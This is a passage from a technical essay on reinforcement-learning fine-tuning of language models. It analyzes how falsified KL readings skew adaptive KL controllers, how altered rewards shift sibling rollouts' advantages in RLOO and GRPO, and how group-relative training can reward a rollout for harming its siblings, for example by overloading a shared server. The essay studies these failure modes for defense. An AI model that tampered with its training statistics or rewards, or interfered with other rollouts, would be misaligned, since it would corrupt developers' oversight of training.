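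A short genuine answer could hardly produce that number. The style tasks used 24-token continuations, so the model would have to give every token more than 100 billion times the probability that the original model gives it. A long agent run could reach it more easily. If the other rollouts have 500 tokens each and a divergence of 0.012 nats per token, a run of 16,000 tokens would reach it at 0.039 nats per token, about three times their rate.

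A genuine rollout cannot lower the mean in the same way. Trainers estimate a rollout's divergence as the log-probability of its text under the current model minus that under the original model. This estimate can be negative for a single rollout, although the true divergence cannot. But the current model generates an answer whose estimate is $-k$ or lower with a probability of at most $e^{-k}$:

$$\sum_{y:\,\pi(y)\le e^{-k}\rho(y)}\pi(y)\;\le\; e^{-k}\sum_y\rho(y)=e^{-k}$$

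Here $\pi$ is the current model and $\rho$ is the original one. An estimate of −608, which would lower the mean by 1.2, practically never occurs by chance. A single estimate that low is evidence of a false record or of a mismatch between the probabilities used for sampling and those used for scoring.

If every batch contains one rollout at 620 nats, the rising penalty pulls the other rollouts back towards the original model until their average is about 4.8 nats. This returns the batch mean to 6, and β settles. The other rollouts then train under a stricter limit than the developers chose.

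Libraries also differ in how much one rollout counts toward the KL statistic. When the KL penalty is part of the reward, OpenDILab's training library LightRFT weights rollouts by length within each minibatch (OpenDILab, *Source code for lightrft.trainer.ppo_trainer*). On a single device, a rollout of 16,000 tokens alongside seven of 500 therefore gets 82% of the weight in its minibatch. When the penalty is a separate term in the loss, the same code weights all rollouts in a minibatch equally.

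### How this differs from a changed advantage

A false KL reading changes how much an answer's quality counts relative to staying close to the original model, whereas a false reward changes the recorded quality itself. For example, suppose a trainer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, uses RLOO, and samples two answers to one prompt. Answer A earns a reward of 1 and has a KL estimate of 10, while answer B earns 0 and has a KL estimate of 2. With β at 0.15, their penalized rewards are −0.5 and −0.3, so A has an advantage of −0.2 and training discourages it.

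If the controller receives falsely low KL readings for 18 updates, β falls below 0.125 and A's advantage becomes positive. After about 67 updates, β is 0.075 and A's advantage is 0.4. The rewards, group labels and KL estimates for these two answers are correct throughout. The false readings may have come from rollouts that the trainer discarded weeks earlier. In GRPO, where the penalty is a separate term in the loss, the advantages would stay the same, but the pull towards the original model would weaken by half.

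The change applies to every prompt in every later batch until the controller corrects it. An altered reward can also have lasting effects because it changes the model's weights, but the trainer uses the wrong advantage in only one batch. Rerunning the grader would expose an altered reward but not a false KL statistic.

The effect of a single false reading fades as correct readings follow. Under the normal-distribution assumption above, a β that is 1% too high lowers the true divergence by 2%, and each correct reading then removes about a tenth of the excess in β. After a long series of false readings, β can move back by at most 1% per update. This limit slows the damage from false readings but also delays the response to correct ones. In Hugging Face's experiments with a larger GPT-2 model, an overly aggressive optimizer pushed the divergence to 17.5 in one run, almost three times the listed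 target, even though no one had falsified a reading.

Restarting a run can remove the error. LightRFT creates its controller with the initial coefficient each time the trainer starts, and the only extra state the trainer passes to its checkpoint function is the number of samples used. A restart therefore also discards any legitimate adjustment to the coefficient.

### The figure on the dashboard and the figure in the controller

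The KL divergence can appear in several places during a run, and only one of them affects the coefficient β. *Regression Report*, a dashboard that compares OpenAI's original code with Hugging Face's reproduction, plots both values, but editing those plots would not change training.

In LightRFT, the trainer stores each update's statistics in an in-memory dictionary. It passes the KL entry to the controller, then sends the same dictionary to the logging code. If someone changes the entry before the controller uses it, β changes and the log records the same false number, so comparing β with the logged KL would not expose the change. If someone changes the entry after the controller uses it but before it is logged, only the log is wrong.

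The controller in verl likewise receives the current KL as an argument to its update function rather than reading it from a log. The function in AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module*, which lists verl and OpenRLHF as references, takes the same kind of argument. Any protection therefore has to cover the calculation that supplies this argument, including the stored log-probabilities. verl also has a fixed controller whose update function accepts a KL value but does not use it, so the same false number would leave β unchanged in a run with that controller.

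The coefficient β is also worth plotting. If readings are always half the true value, the plotted divergence stays on target while β falls below its usual level. A low β is only weak evidence of false readings, though, because different seeds need different coefficients to reach the same divergence, which was the original reason for the controller.

### How common adaptive control is now

Adaptive KL control used to be the default in TRL. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a manual page for an older version, lists PPO settings that turn it on with an initial coefficient of 0.2, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. Lambert notes that version 0.11.4 still had the controller and that a later rewrite removed it. He says practitioners have moved to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, to no KL penalty.

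His examples from 2026 include GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, which use neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. The Hugging Face recipe for GSPO, a variant of GRPO, also sets β to zero.

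Several libraries still include the adaptive KL controller. LightRFT uses a fixed coefficient unless the user sets a target, and AgentScope's module also leaves adaptation off by default. verl lets users choose a fixed or adaptive coefficient, and PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* page documents a version for the TorchRL library. Adaptive control is a minority choice, but *PowerGenie* used it recently. Published recipes may not reflect companies' unpublished runs.

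When β is zero, the measured divergence can be logged without being used in any penalty, as in a GRPO run Lambert shows of about a million episodes on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Falsifying the logged number in that run would change no update. A false reading would not affect a fixed penalty either, though a fixed penalty gave minimal protection against the poisoned answers in the decentralized experiments of Blagoev and colleagues.

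Newer recipes for tool-using agents limit a different divergence, the one between the model that generated a rollout and the model now in training. Long runs and delayed updates make the two drift apart. DPPO, for example, estimates this divergence for each token and excludes the gradients of tokens where it is too large. A false log-probability here mainly affects whether the rollout's own tokens contribute to the update, because the trainer does not use it to set a coefficient for other rollouts.

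### Other settings that depend on training statistics

Any rule that adjusts a shared setting from a measured average can carry a false figure forward in the same way. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with a method that adjusts the optimizer's step size after each batch, using a rule similar to their KL rule. A false divergence there would change how far every later update moves the model. AdaRFT, an extension for verl, adjusts the difficulty of the training prompts according to the gap between the measured reward and a target success rate (0.5 in its example). False successes would make the prompts too hard for the model, and false failures would make them easier. A rule that adjusted an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, to reach a target entropy would have the same weakness. Lambert also mentions controllers from constrained reinforcement learning that set a penalty with a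 full PID rule, the standard feedback rule in engineering. The rule includes a running sum of past errors, so a false reading stays in the sum until errors in the opposite direction cancel it.

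## Whether the effect on siblings cancels on average

When someone alters one reward, RLOO and GRPO change the advantages of siblings whose own records are correct. A serious objection to counting those changes as damage is that the altered reward reaches a sibling through its baseline, and a baseline that does not depend on a rollout's own actions adds nothing to that rollout's expected gradient. The effect on the siblings would then average to zero over all the answers the model might have sampled, and only the altered rollout's own term would matter.

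### The proof, and what one update does

Write $u_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ for the gradient of rollout $i$ and $b_i$ for its baseline. A constant baseline drops out of the expected gradient because $u_i$ averages to zero over all possible answers. RLOO's baseline varies with the siblings' rewards, but holding the siblings fixed makes it a constant too:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_iu_i]=\mathbb{E}\big[b_i\,\mathbb{E}[u_i\mid\text{siblings}]\big]=0$$

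*Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) points out that each sample can have a different baseline, as long as the baseline does not depend on that sample. A false reward for a sibling does not break this condition.

A single update is another matter. If someone raises $r_j$ by $d$, the altered rollout's advantage rises by $d$ and each sibling's falls by $d/(G-1)$. Before the trainer divides by the number of rollouts, the update changes by

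$$d\left(u_j-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i\ne j}u_i\right)$$

The sum, divided by $G-1$, is the siblings' mean gradient. This mean is zero on average, so the expected change is $\mathbb{E}[d\,u_j]$, but the mean gradient is seldom exactly zero in a single group.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 12.5% of the time. One weight, the log-odds of the right answer, controls this probability. The gradient is then 0.875 for a right answer and −0.125 for a wrong one. In a group of eight, the grader's 0 for one wrong answer becomes a 1, so $d=1$. The effect on the weight under RLOO depends on how many of the seven siblings are right:

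| Right answers among the siblings | Probability | Altered rollout's term | Siblings' terms | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | −0.125 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
| 2 | 17% | −0.125 | −0.161 | −0.286 |
| 3 or more | 5% | −0.125 | −0.304 or lower | −0.429 or lower |
| Average | | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |

The average effect matches the proof's prediction, but no individual group has an effect of exactly that size. In two groups out of five, the false success has no effect because all eight answers are identical. In about one in five, it does more than twice the average damage.

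One experiment with language models supports the objection. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant. With a baseline of 0, the model learned only from correct answers, and with a baseline of 1, only from incorrect ones. Both versions reached about the same single-attempt accuracy as standard GRPO, even though this changes the baseline far more than one false reward would. However, the runs met the conditions of the proof unusually well, because they used each rollout only with the model that had produced it and left out GRPO's division by answer length. The paper notes that an earlier study got better results from the version that learns only from incorrect answers.

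### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's group mean includes the rollout's own reward. This breaks the condition but does little harm, because the resulting advantage is the RLOO advantage times a constant. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write GPU code, shows that the expected gradient is multiplied by $1-1/G$, which makes it 12.5% smaller for a group of eight.

The proof fails when advantages are divided by the standard deviation, because the standard deviation also includes the rollout's own reward. An altered reward changes this divisor for every advantage, so the shift in a sibling's advantage depends on that sibling's own reward and is no longer constant across the sibling's possible answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* identifies this division as the only step that changes what training maximizes. With pass/fail rewards and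 large groups, GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the success rate $p$.

In the two-answer example, GRPO's average change is −0.283 from the altered rollout's own term and −0.265 from the siblings' terms, so the siblings nearly double the average damage. A false success usually raises the standard deviation because most answers to this prompt are wrong, and the higher standard deviation shrinks the advantages that would have taught the model the right answer. If the success rate is 87.5% instead, a false success usually lowers the standard deviation. The siblings' terms then average +0.265 and offset a small part of the −1.98 from the altered rollout's own term.

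*SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for conversation, proves that GRPO's expected update approaches the correct direction as the group size $G$ grows, with an error proportional to $1/G$. This result concerns the whole update, but one altered rollout is also only $1/G$ of the group, so its effect through its siblings does not shrink relative to its direct effect. With 64 rollouts and a 12.5% success rate, the effect through the siblings is nearly three times as large as the direct effect, although both are small compared with the group's total update.

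### When rewards decide which groups count

The average in the proof covers every group the model could produce. The rewards in a group whose answers all pass or all fail provide no training signal, and some trainers discard such groups. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, studied the remaining groups. They compared the usual advantage estimate (the reward minus the group mean) with the true advantage (the reward minus the model's actual success rate on that prompt).

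Over all groups, the advantage estimate is correct on average. Over mixed groups alone, it is too low for prompts with a success rate below one half and too high for prompts above it. For example, a mixed group of eight has at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125. If the true success rate is 0.05, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, and every advantage is too low. For groups of two to eight, and assuming that all success rates are equally common, Yang and colleagues calculate that the estimate is too low more than 63% of the time on prompts with success rates below one half, and more than 78% of the time on those below one quarter. They prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. A false success on a hard prompt adds to the bias by raising the baseline further.

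The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Yang and colleagues say they do not claim a bias over all groups, and groups with equal rewards add nothing to the gradient. Under RLOO, the average update over a prompt's mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, points in the correct direction but is larger than the average over all groups. At a 12.5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight are mixed, so it is 1.52 times as large.

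When the trainer replaces filtered prompts with others, as DAPO does, an altered reward can also change which other prompts enter the batch. This effect does not pass through a baseline, so the proof gives no reason to expect it to cancel.

A filter on single rollouts breaks the condition more directly. In its second round of sampling, EFRame drops the failures after computing the advantages, so a rollout's own reward determines whether its term counts. The average gradient of the successful answers is not zero, because following it makes success more likely. A false success that raises their baseline therefore weakens learning on average, even without division by the standard deviation.

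### When the alteration depends on the siblings

The siblings' terms average to zero only if $d$ is unrelated to what the siblings wrote. Suppose, in the two-answer example, that someone falsifies the reward only if at least one sibling is right. Under RLOO, the altered rollout's own term then averages −0.076 over all groups and the siblings' terms average −0.049. The total is −0.125, the same as when every group contains a false success, because the 39% of alterations that were omitted had no effect.

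Such a dependence can arise without intent, for example when a judge model reads all the answers together and misjudges one because of another. The proof also assumes that a rollout cannot influence its siblings' rewards, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that violate this assumption.

### Clipping, repeated passes and answer length

When PPO or GRPO takes several gradient steps on the same rollouts, clipping the probability ratios removes some tokens from the gradient. Which tokens are removed depends on the rollout's text, so the average gradient of the remaining tokens need not be zero.

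Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give an exact expression for one consequence. Let $\ell(\rho,A)$ be a token's contribution to the objective at ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, and let $D(\rho)$ be the distance by which $\rho$ lies outside the band. Then

$$\ell(\rho,A)+\ell(\rho,-A)=-|A|\,D(\rho)$$

Inside the band, the right side is zero, so opposite errors in the advantage cancel. Outside the band, these errors leave a penalty that pulls the ratio back. All ratios equal 1 at the first step on a fresh batch, so this problem begins with the second step. By then the model's weights also depend on the batch, including its false reward, so the later gradients do too. The widely used optimizer Adam adds another nonlinearity because it rescales each gradient according to the size of recent ones.

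GRPO's original loss also averages over the tokens of each answer, which divides the answer's gradient by its length $L_i$. The average of $u_i/L_i$ is the gradient of the expected value of $1/L$, and is zero only if changing the weights would not change that value. A false success that raises the siblings' baseline therefore favours longer answers on average, because it lowers every sibling's advantage and a longer answer spreads that reduction over more tokens.

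### Few visits to each prompt

Even where the proof holds in full, it describes an average over many samples, and training draws only some of them. In the two-answer example under RLOO, the siblings' terms have a standard deviation of 0.125, the same size as the altered rollout's own term. If the same alteration recurred in many independent groups while the model stayed the same, the total of the altered rollouts' own terms would grow in proportion to the number of groups, while the siblings' total would typically grow only with its square root. After 33 groups, the siblings' total would typically be 17% of the altered rollouts' total. If *DeepSeekMath* drew 16 questions per update from its 144,000, it needed 9,000 updates to reach each question once.

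A defender of the objection can reply that ordinary sampling already makes updates vary. In the same example, an untampered RLOO update has a standard deviation of 0.72, so the siblings' terms add little to the existing randomness. Groups for other prompts may also average out some of the error, to the extent that those groups update the same weights.

Whether such randomness averages out depends on whether early updates influence later ones. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that a baseline can affect where training ends even though it doesn't change the expected gradient. They used a bandit problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the value that minimizes variance; the two produce equally noisy gradients. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs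 settled on the best action, but with the lower one, some settled on the second-best.

A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so training reinforces whatever action the learner tries, and the learner may never return to a better one. In a simpler problem with two actions and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the step size. By this logic, erasing a success is riskier for the siblings than adding a false one, because erasing a success lowers their baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reached a related conclusion, that a baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive and only secondarily, if at all, by reducing variance.

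These results come from small problems and from the natural policy gradient, which takes very large steps on rare actions. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient converges on the two-action problem. They also changed the baseline at every step, whereas one false reward changes it once. No such divergence appeared in the comparison of constant baselines in language models, so the bandit results show that lasting effects are possible, not that they are common.

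### Experiments with random reward errors

Three studies looked at how wrong or noisy rewards affect models trained with group-based methods, but none isolated the effect on siblings.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and sampled 16 answers per problem. They flipped test results at random during training, then measured performance on 90 other problems using the correct results. The flips could affect one test of one answer, all tests of one answer, one test across all 16 answers, or every test of all 16 answers. They drew new errors each time a problem came up.

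Most of the runs used the last of these structures, in which a group's results are either all correct or all inverted. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If the normal advantage is $A$ and the error rate is $p$, the expected advantage is therefore $(1-2p)A$, which has the same sign as $A$ as long as $p$ is below one half. At an error rate of 20%, it is 60% of its normal size.

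In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) flipped each answer's reward independently, with separate rates for false successes ($\rho^+$) and erased successes ($\rho^-$). They prove that this shrinks the expected gradient of Dr. GRPO by the factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, and show that it lowers the success rate at which GRPO with a KL penalty settles. The penalty keeps its strength while the reward signal weakens, so the model stays closer to its starting point. In GRPO, the noise also changes the standard deviation of the rewards, which affects the size of the gradient.

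| Study | Model and task | What the errors affect | Error rate | Score without noise | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Whole group | 20% | 0.890 | 0.884 |
| | | Whole group | 30% | 0.890 | 0.870 |
| | | Whole group | 40% | 0.890 | 0.806 |
| | | Whole group | 50% | 0.890 | 0.355 |
| | | One test for the whole group | 10% | 0.884 | 0.881 |
| | | All tests of one answer | 10% | 0.884 | 0.863 |
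| | | Single tests of one answer | 10% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics | Each answer | 10% false successes, 20% erased | 74.3% | 69.4% |
| | | Each answer | 30% and 40% | 74.3% | 62.2% |
| | Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | Each answer | 10% and 20% | 52.2% | 39.5% |
| | | Each answer | 30% and 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B, competition mathematics | Each answer | 10% and 20% | 52.8% | 51.0% |
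| | | Each answer | 30% and 40% | 52.8% | 52.6% |

(Scores for Python are average test rewards. The rows for whole-group errors average two late evaluations, and the other Python rows give the last one. The results for mathematics are for Dr. GRPO.)

In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, whole-group noise of up to 20% lowered scores by less than one point on average, though the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This noise structure is also the least informative about siblings, because inverting a whole group never makes one rollout's record wrong beside correct records and so cannot blur the comparison between them. Errors confined to single answers can, and at a rate of 10% they lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about two points and GLM4 9B's by about five, from 0.884 to 0.835. These comparisons rest on only one or two noisy runs each.

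The set-up also favoured averaging. By the last evaluation in the table, each problem had come up about 33 times, with new errors every time. Even the run with 50% noise retained some correct information, because the penalty for answers without a code block was never inverted.

El Mansouri and colleagues mostly found larger losses than Plesner and colleagues did, which suggests that an expected gradient at 70% of its normal size is not always harmless. The two studies differ in task, model size and error structure, so the contrast has no single explanation. One possible cause is the KL penalty, which is part of the objective that El Mansouri and colleagues analyze but which Plesner and colleagues set to zero. The damage also varied between models and was slight for Llama-3.2-3B. When El Mansouri and colleagues tested clipping separately, it stabilized training but did not correct the bias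 from wrong rewards.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* explains why dividing by the standard deviation does harm when a reward model gives graded scores. It treats each score as true quality plus random noise. If eight answers are equally good, their scores differ only because of noise, but GRPO still gives them advantages as large as those in a group with real differences in quality.

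Removing the division when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts. With pass/fail rewards for mathematics, the division made little difference. The experiment did not vary or measure the noise, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

### Why random errors say little about chosen ones

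The synthetic-noise experiments flipped rewards at random. The chance of a false success or false failure depended only on whether the answer was correct, so the noise mostly shrank the expected gradient rather than changing its direction.

Someone who chooses the errors can change the direction. Suppose every answer in some set $B$ gets one extra point of reward, and no other reward changes. The expected gradient then gains the term

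$$\mathbb{E}[d\,u_j]=\nabla_\theta\,P_\theta(B)$$

which is the gradient of the probability that the model gives an answer from $B$. Training treats $B$ as part of the goal. This term belongs to the altered rollouts themselves, so it remains even if every effect on their siblings cancels. It can also reinforce itself, because a model that gives such answers more often collects more false rewards, while a random error rate stays fixed.

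Random and targeted flips can change the same number of rewards. For example, 1,024 groups of eight on prompts with a 1% success rate give about 82 successes among 8,192 rewards. Flipping 1% of the rewards at random leaves 98% of the expected Dr. GRPO gradient, though about half of the recorded successes would then be false and a single update would be much noisier. Flipping only the 82 successes also changes 1% of the rewards, but it leaves no reward signal.

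A weak judge's errors are unintended, but they still depend on the content of the answers. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. The smaller judge recognized over 90% of the passing results but also accepted more failing ones. Each judge was used in one run, and the judges differed in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Plesner and colleagues also state that their random-error experiments do not establish robustness to persistent errors.

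## What group-relative training reinforces when one rollout can affect another

The proof that effects on siblings average to zero assumes that a rollout's actions cannot change its siblings' rewards. Agents in training can break this assumption if they share a resource, such as a server with limited capacity, or if one judge model reads all their answers together. Every recorded reward can then be accurate even though another rollout's actions raised or lowered some of them.

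Shared conditions alone do not cause the problem. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes groups in which all rollouts face the same random tool failures while the model samples each rollout's actions independently. If a failure lowers all eight rewards in a group by the same amount, it cancels out of every advantage. But if one rollout causes the failure, training can make the action that caused it more likely.

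### Credit for lowering the baseline

As before, $u_i$ is the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability, here counting only its own actions, given what it had observed when it took them. Apart from a constant factor, the expected RLOO update is

$$\sum_i\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j\right)u_i\right]$$

If the siblings' rewards depend on rollout $i$, their average no longer drops out of the expectation, and it enters with a minus sign. RLOO therefore reinforces actions that raise a rollout's own reward minus its siblings' average, including actions that do so by lowering that average.

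Maximizing the group's total reward requires a different multiplier. The probability of a whole group is the product of the probabilities of all its rollouts' actions and of the environment's responses, and the responses don't depend directly on the model's weights. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j r_j\right]=\sum_i\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_j r_j\right)u_i\right]$$

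Suppose an action changes its own rollout's reward by $a$ and each sibling's by $b$. The action's credit, meaning the average change in the advantage of the rollout that takes it, is $a-b$ under RLOO. The total reward of the group's $G$ rollouts changes by $a+(G-1)b$. With a baseline that ignores the siblings, the credit is $a$.

The table gives four examples for a group of eight.

| Action | Own reward | Siblings' rewards | Credit in RLOO | Credit if the baseline ignores siblings | Group's total |
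|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloads a shared server | −0.05 | −0.1 each | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| Slows down one sibling | −0.05 | −0.1 for one | −0.036 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Shares a useful file | +0.05 | +0.1 each | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.75 |
| Repairs a shared server | +0.1 | +0.1 each | 0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

When a rollout overloads the server, every rollout's reward falls, including its own. RLOO still reinforces the action because the siblings lose more. Sharing a useful file raises every rollout's reward, but RLOO discourages it because the siblings gain more. GRPO without division by the standard deviation assigns credit with the same signs but seven-eighths the size.

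PPO without whitening would discourage the overload, because its baseline doesn't depend on the siblings' rewards. For the same reason, the siblings' 0.7 loss in reward doesn't affect the rollout's advantage, so PPO would also reinforce overloading the server if it raised the rollout's own reward by 0.01.

Whitening can bring the relative comparison back into PPO because it subtracts the minibatch mean. If all eight rollouts are in one minibatch of $N$ rollouts, the overload lowers that mean by $0.75/N$, so the credit becomes $-0.05+0.75/N$. This is positive only if the minibatch has fewer than 15 rollouts. In a minibatch of 1,024, it is still −0.049.

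The incentive for an action that harms every sibling equally is the same at any group size, because $a-b$ does not depend on $G$. Harming a single sibling raises the advantage less in a larger group, because RLOO divides the harm by $G-1$.

### When all eight rollouts do the same

Suppose all eight rollouts would otherwise earn the same reward, and several of them overload the server. The table shows how their rewards and RLOO advantages change.

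| Rollouts that overload the server | Advantage of each | Advantage of each other rollout | Reward change for each | Reward change for each other rollout | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.050 | −0.007 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.75 |
| 4 | +0.029 | −0.029 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −3.00 |
| 7 | +0.007 | −0.050 | −0.65 | −0.70 | −5.25 |
| 8 | 0 | – | −0.75 | – | −6.00 |

Rollouts that overload the server earn 0.05 more than those that don't, however many already do it, so on average training keeps making the action more common. Once all eight do it, the advantages are zero, but each rollout earns 0.75 less than if none did. The rewards then don't favor stopping, because a single rollout that stopped would earn 0.05 more while its siblings would earn 0.1 more, making its advantage −0.05.

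Overloading the server never raises a rollout's own reward. It only improves that reward relative to the rewards of the other rollouts in its group. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do.

If one rollout overloads the server and the rewards are otherwise equal, standard GRPO magnifies the small reward gap and gives that rollout an advantage of 2.646, the same as a lone success would get. If ordinary successes and failures already give the group's rewards a standard deviation of 0.5, the overload adds only about 0.09 to the rollout's advantage.

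The loss would show up in a log of mean rewards, though a developer might blame it on an unreliable server. It can be harder to see when the reward is a comparison. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write long texts and scores each text against others for the same query. These scores don't show absolute quality, so the paper measures progress with separate evaluations and uses training rewards only to check that the scoring works.

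### The tournament theorem

In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider rewards that depend on the whole group by design, such as a bonus for answers that differ from the others. For each answer, they define its own value as the reward it can expect for itself, and its externality as the total reward its siblings can expect given that answer. The expected update follows the gradient of

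$$\text{own value}+\alpha\times\text{externality}$$

in which each answer's values stay fixed while the gradient changes its probability. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 for the gradient of the group's total reward and 0 for a baseline that does not depend on the group. For RLOO, and for GRPO without division by the standard deviation, it is $-1/(G-1)$. In the server example, the action changes its own value by −0.05 and its externality by −0.7. With $\alpha=-1/7$, these add up to the credit of +0.05 derived above.

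Gao and colleagues call GRPO a tournament because each answer's payoff is its reward minus its siblings' average, so the payoffs always add up to zero. They compare it to natural selection in small populations, which can favour spite (behaviour that harms others without benefiting the individual). They argue that a developer might reasonably want $\alpha$ to be 1 or 0, but would never want to reward an answer for lowering the others' rewards.

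For the diversity bonuses they study, GRPO moves closer to the $\alpha=0$ result as the group grows, because each answer's total effect on its siblings stays about the same size while its weight shrinks. The server example behaves differently because a larger group also has more siblings to harm, which exactly offsets the smaller weight.

The theorem assumes that the model samples the answers independently and that the reward treats all siblings alike. Interacting agents can violate the independence assumption, because one agent's actions may depend on what another has done. The RLOO expression above does not need independence, because it conditions each rollout's actions on what that rollout had observed. Neither result gives a formula for GRPO when it divides by the standard deviation in groups larger than two.

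### What happened in trained models

To test the theory, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on a simple task with four possible answers. Before training, they predicted the model's final probability for each answer. In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gave an exact prediction, the absolute errors in the four probabilities added up to at most 0.018.

Two larger experiments compared GRPO with Team-GRPO, a corrected method that sets $\alpha$ to 1. Neither method divided by the standard deviation in the runs below.

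| Measure | Answers per prompt in training | Untrained model | GRPO | No group baseline | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error against human opinion (lower is better) | 2 | 0.197 | 0.491 | 0.131 | 0.081 |
| | 8 | 0.197 | 0.179 | – | 0.077 |
| Distinct answers among 10 samples (higher is better) | 2 | 4.33 | 2.65 | – | 4.56 |
| | 8 | 4.33 | 3.51 | – | 4.55 |

In the opinion experiment, the model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward favoured common answers but penalised each answer for matching the others sampled for the same question, so a model would earn the highest average reward by reproducing the country's distribution of opinion. With two answers per question, a match lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the penalty cancels out of the advantages. GRPO then trained the model to give the most common answer almost every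 time.

The second experiment used open-ended prompts and multiplied each answer's quality by $1+2d$, where $d$ is its average distance in meaning from its siblings. If two answers have qualities 0.5 and 1 and a distance of 1, their rewards are 1.5 and 3. If the weaker answer then becomes equivalent in meaning to the stronger one without changing in quality, the rewards fall to 0.5 and 1. The weaker answer loses 1 and the stronger loses 2, so RLOO gives the weaker answer a credit of +1 for a change that lowers both rewards, the same pattern as in the server example. The stronger answer gets a credit of −1 for becoming more similar.

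GRPO with two answers per prompt made the model's answers less varied than before training, although the average quality of a single answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the trained model picked 23 in seven of ten samples. Increasing the weight on diversity from 0.25 to 2 made answers in the training groups more alike, as the theory predicts.

Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, did no better in the opinion experiment, with an error of 0.508 for groups of two. In theory, clipping probability ratios does not change where training settles, and simulations with up to eight passes over each batch ended close to the predicted points.

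These results show that the negative weight affects what language models learn, but not that an agent would learn to interfere with another agent's run. The answers affected each other only through the scoring formula, and this happened in every group, so the model did not have to discover the effect. The correction is also harder to apply to agents. Team-GRPO credits an answer with the change it causes in the group's mean reward, which requires knowing what rewards the siblings would have received without it. The trainer can recalculate rewards that depend on the distance between texts, but if one rollout overloaded a server its siblings were using, the trainer would probably have to run the siblings again.

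### Sabotage under relative pay

Economists have studied the same incentive among workers. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that paying workers by rank can be as efficient as paying them by output if they are indifferent to risk. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when pay depends on comparisons with colleagues, narrowing the pay gaps within the group reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm, so some narrowing is efficient. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory experiment with people, found that larger pay gaps increased both effort and sabotage.

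The analogy supports the direction of the incentive but not Lazear's remedy, a smaller pay gap. For a worker, sabotage can have drawbacks that don't depend on pay, such as effort or the risk of being caught. A smaller pay gap reduces the gain but not those drawbacks, so sabotage may stop being worthwhile. In the server example, what the rollout loses by tampering is part of its reward, so it shrinks with the gain. Halving all rewards halves the RLOO credit from 0.05 to 0.025 but leaves it positive. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo even that reduction.

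Workers also have to recognize that harming a colleague would help them, whereas a model does not need to reason about its sibling rollouts or even know that they exist. If an action tends to lower the siblings' rewards by more than it lowers the reward of the rollout that takes it, the update makes that action more likely, whatever led the model to take it.

### What the argument requires

For group-relative training to reinforce harm to other rollouts, a rollout must be able to affect the rewards of others in its group. In RLOO, harm to rollouts for other prompts doesn't change an action's credit, because their rewards aren't in the baseline. If the overloaded server handled a batch of 1,024 rollouts and the overload lowered each of the other rollouts' rewards by 0.1, the action's credit would still be 0.05, although the batch's total reward would fall by about 102.

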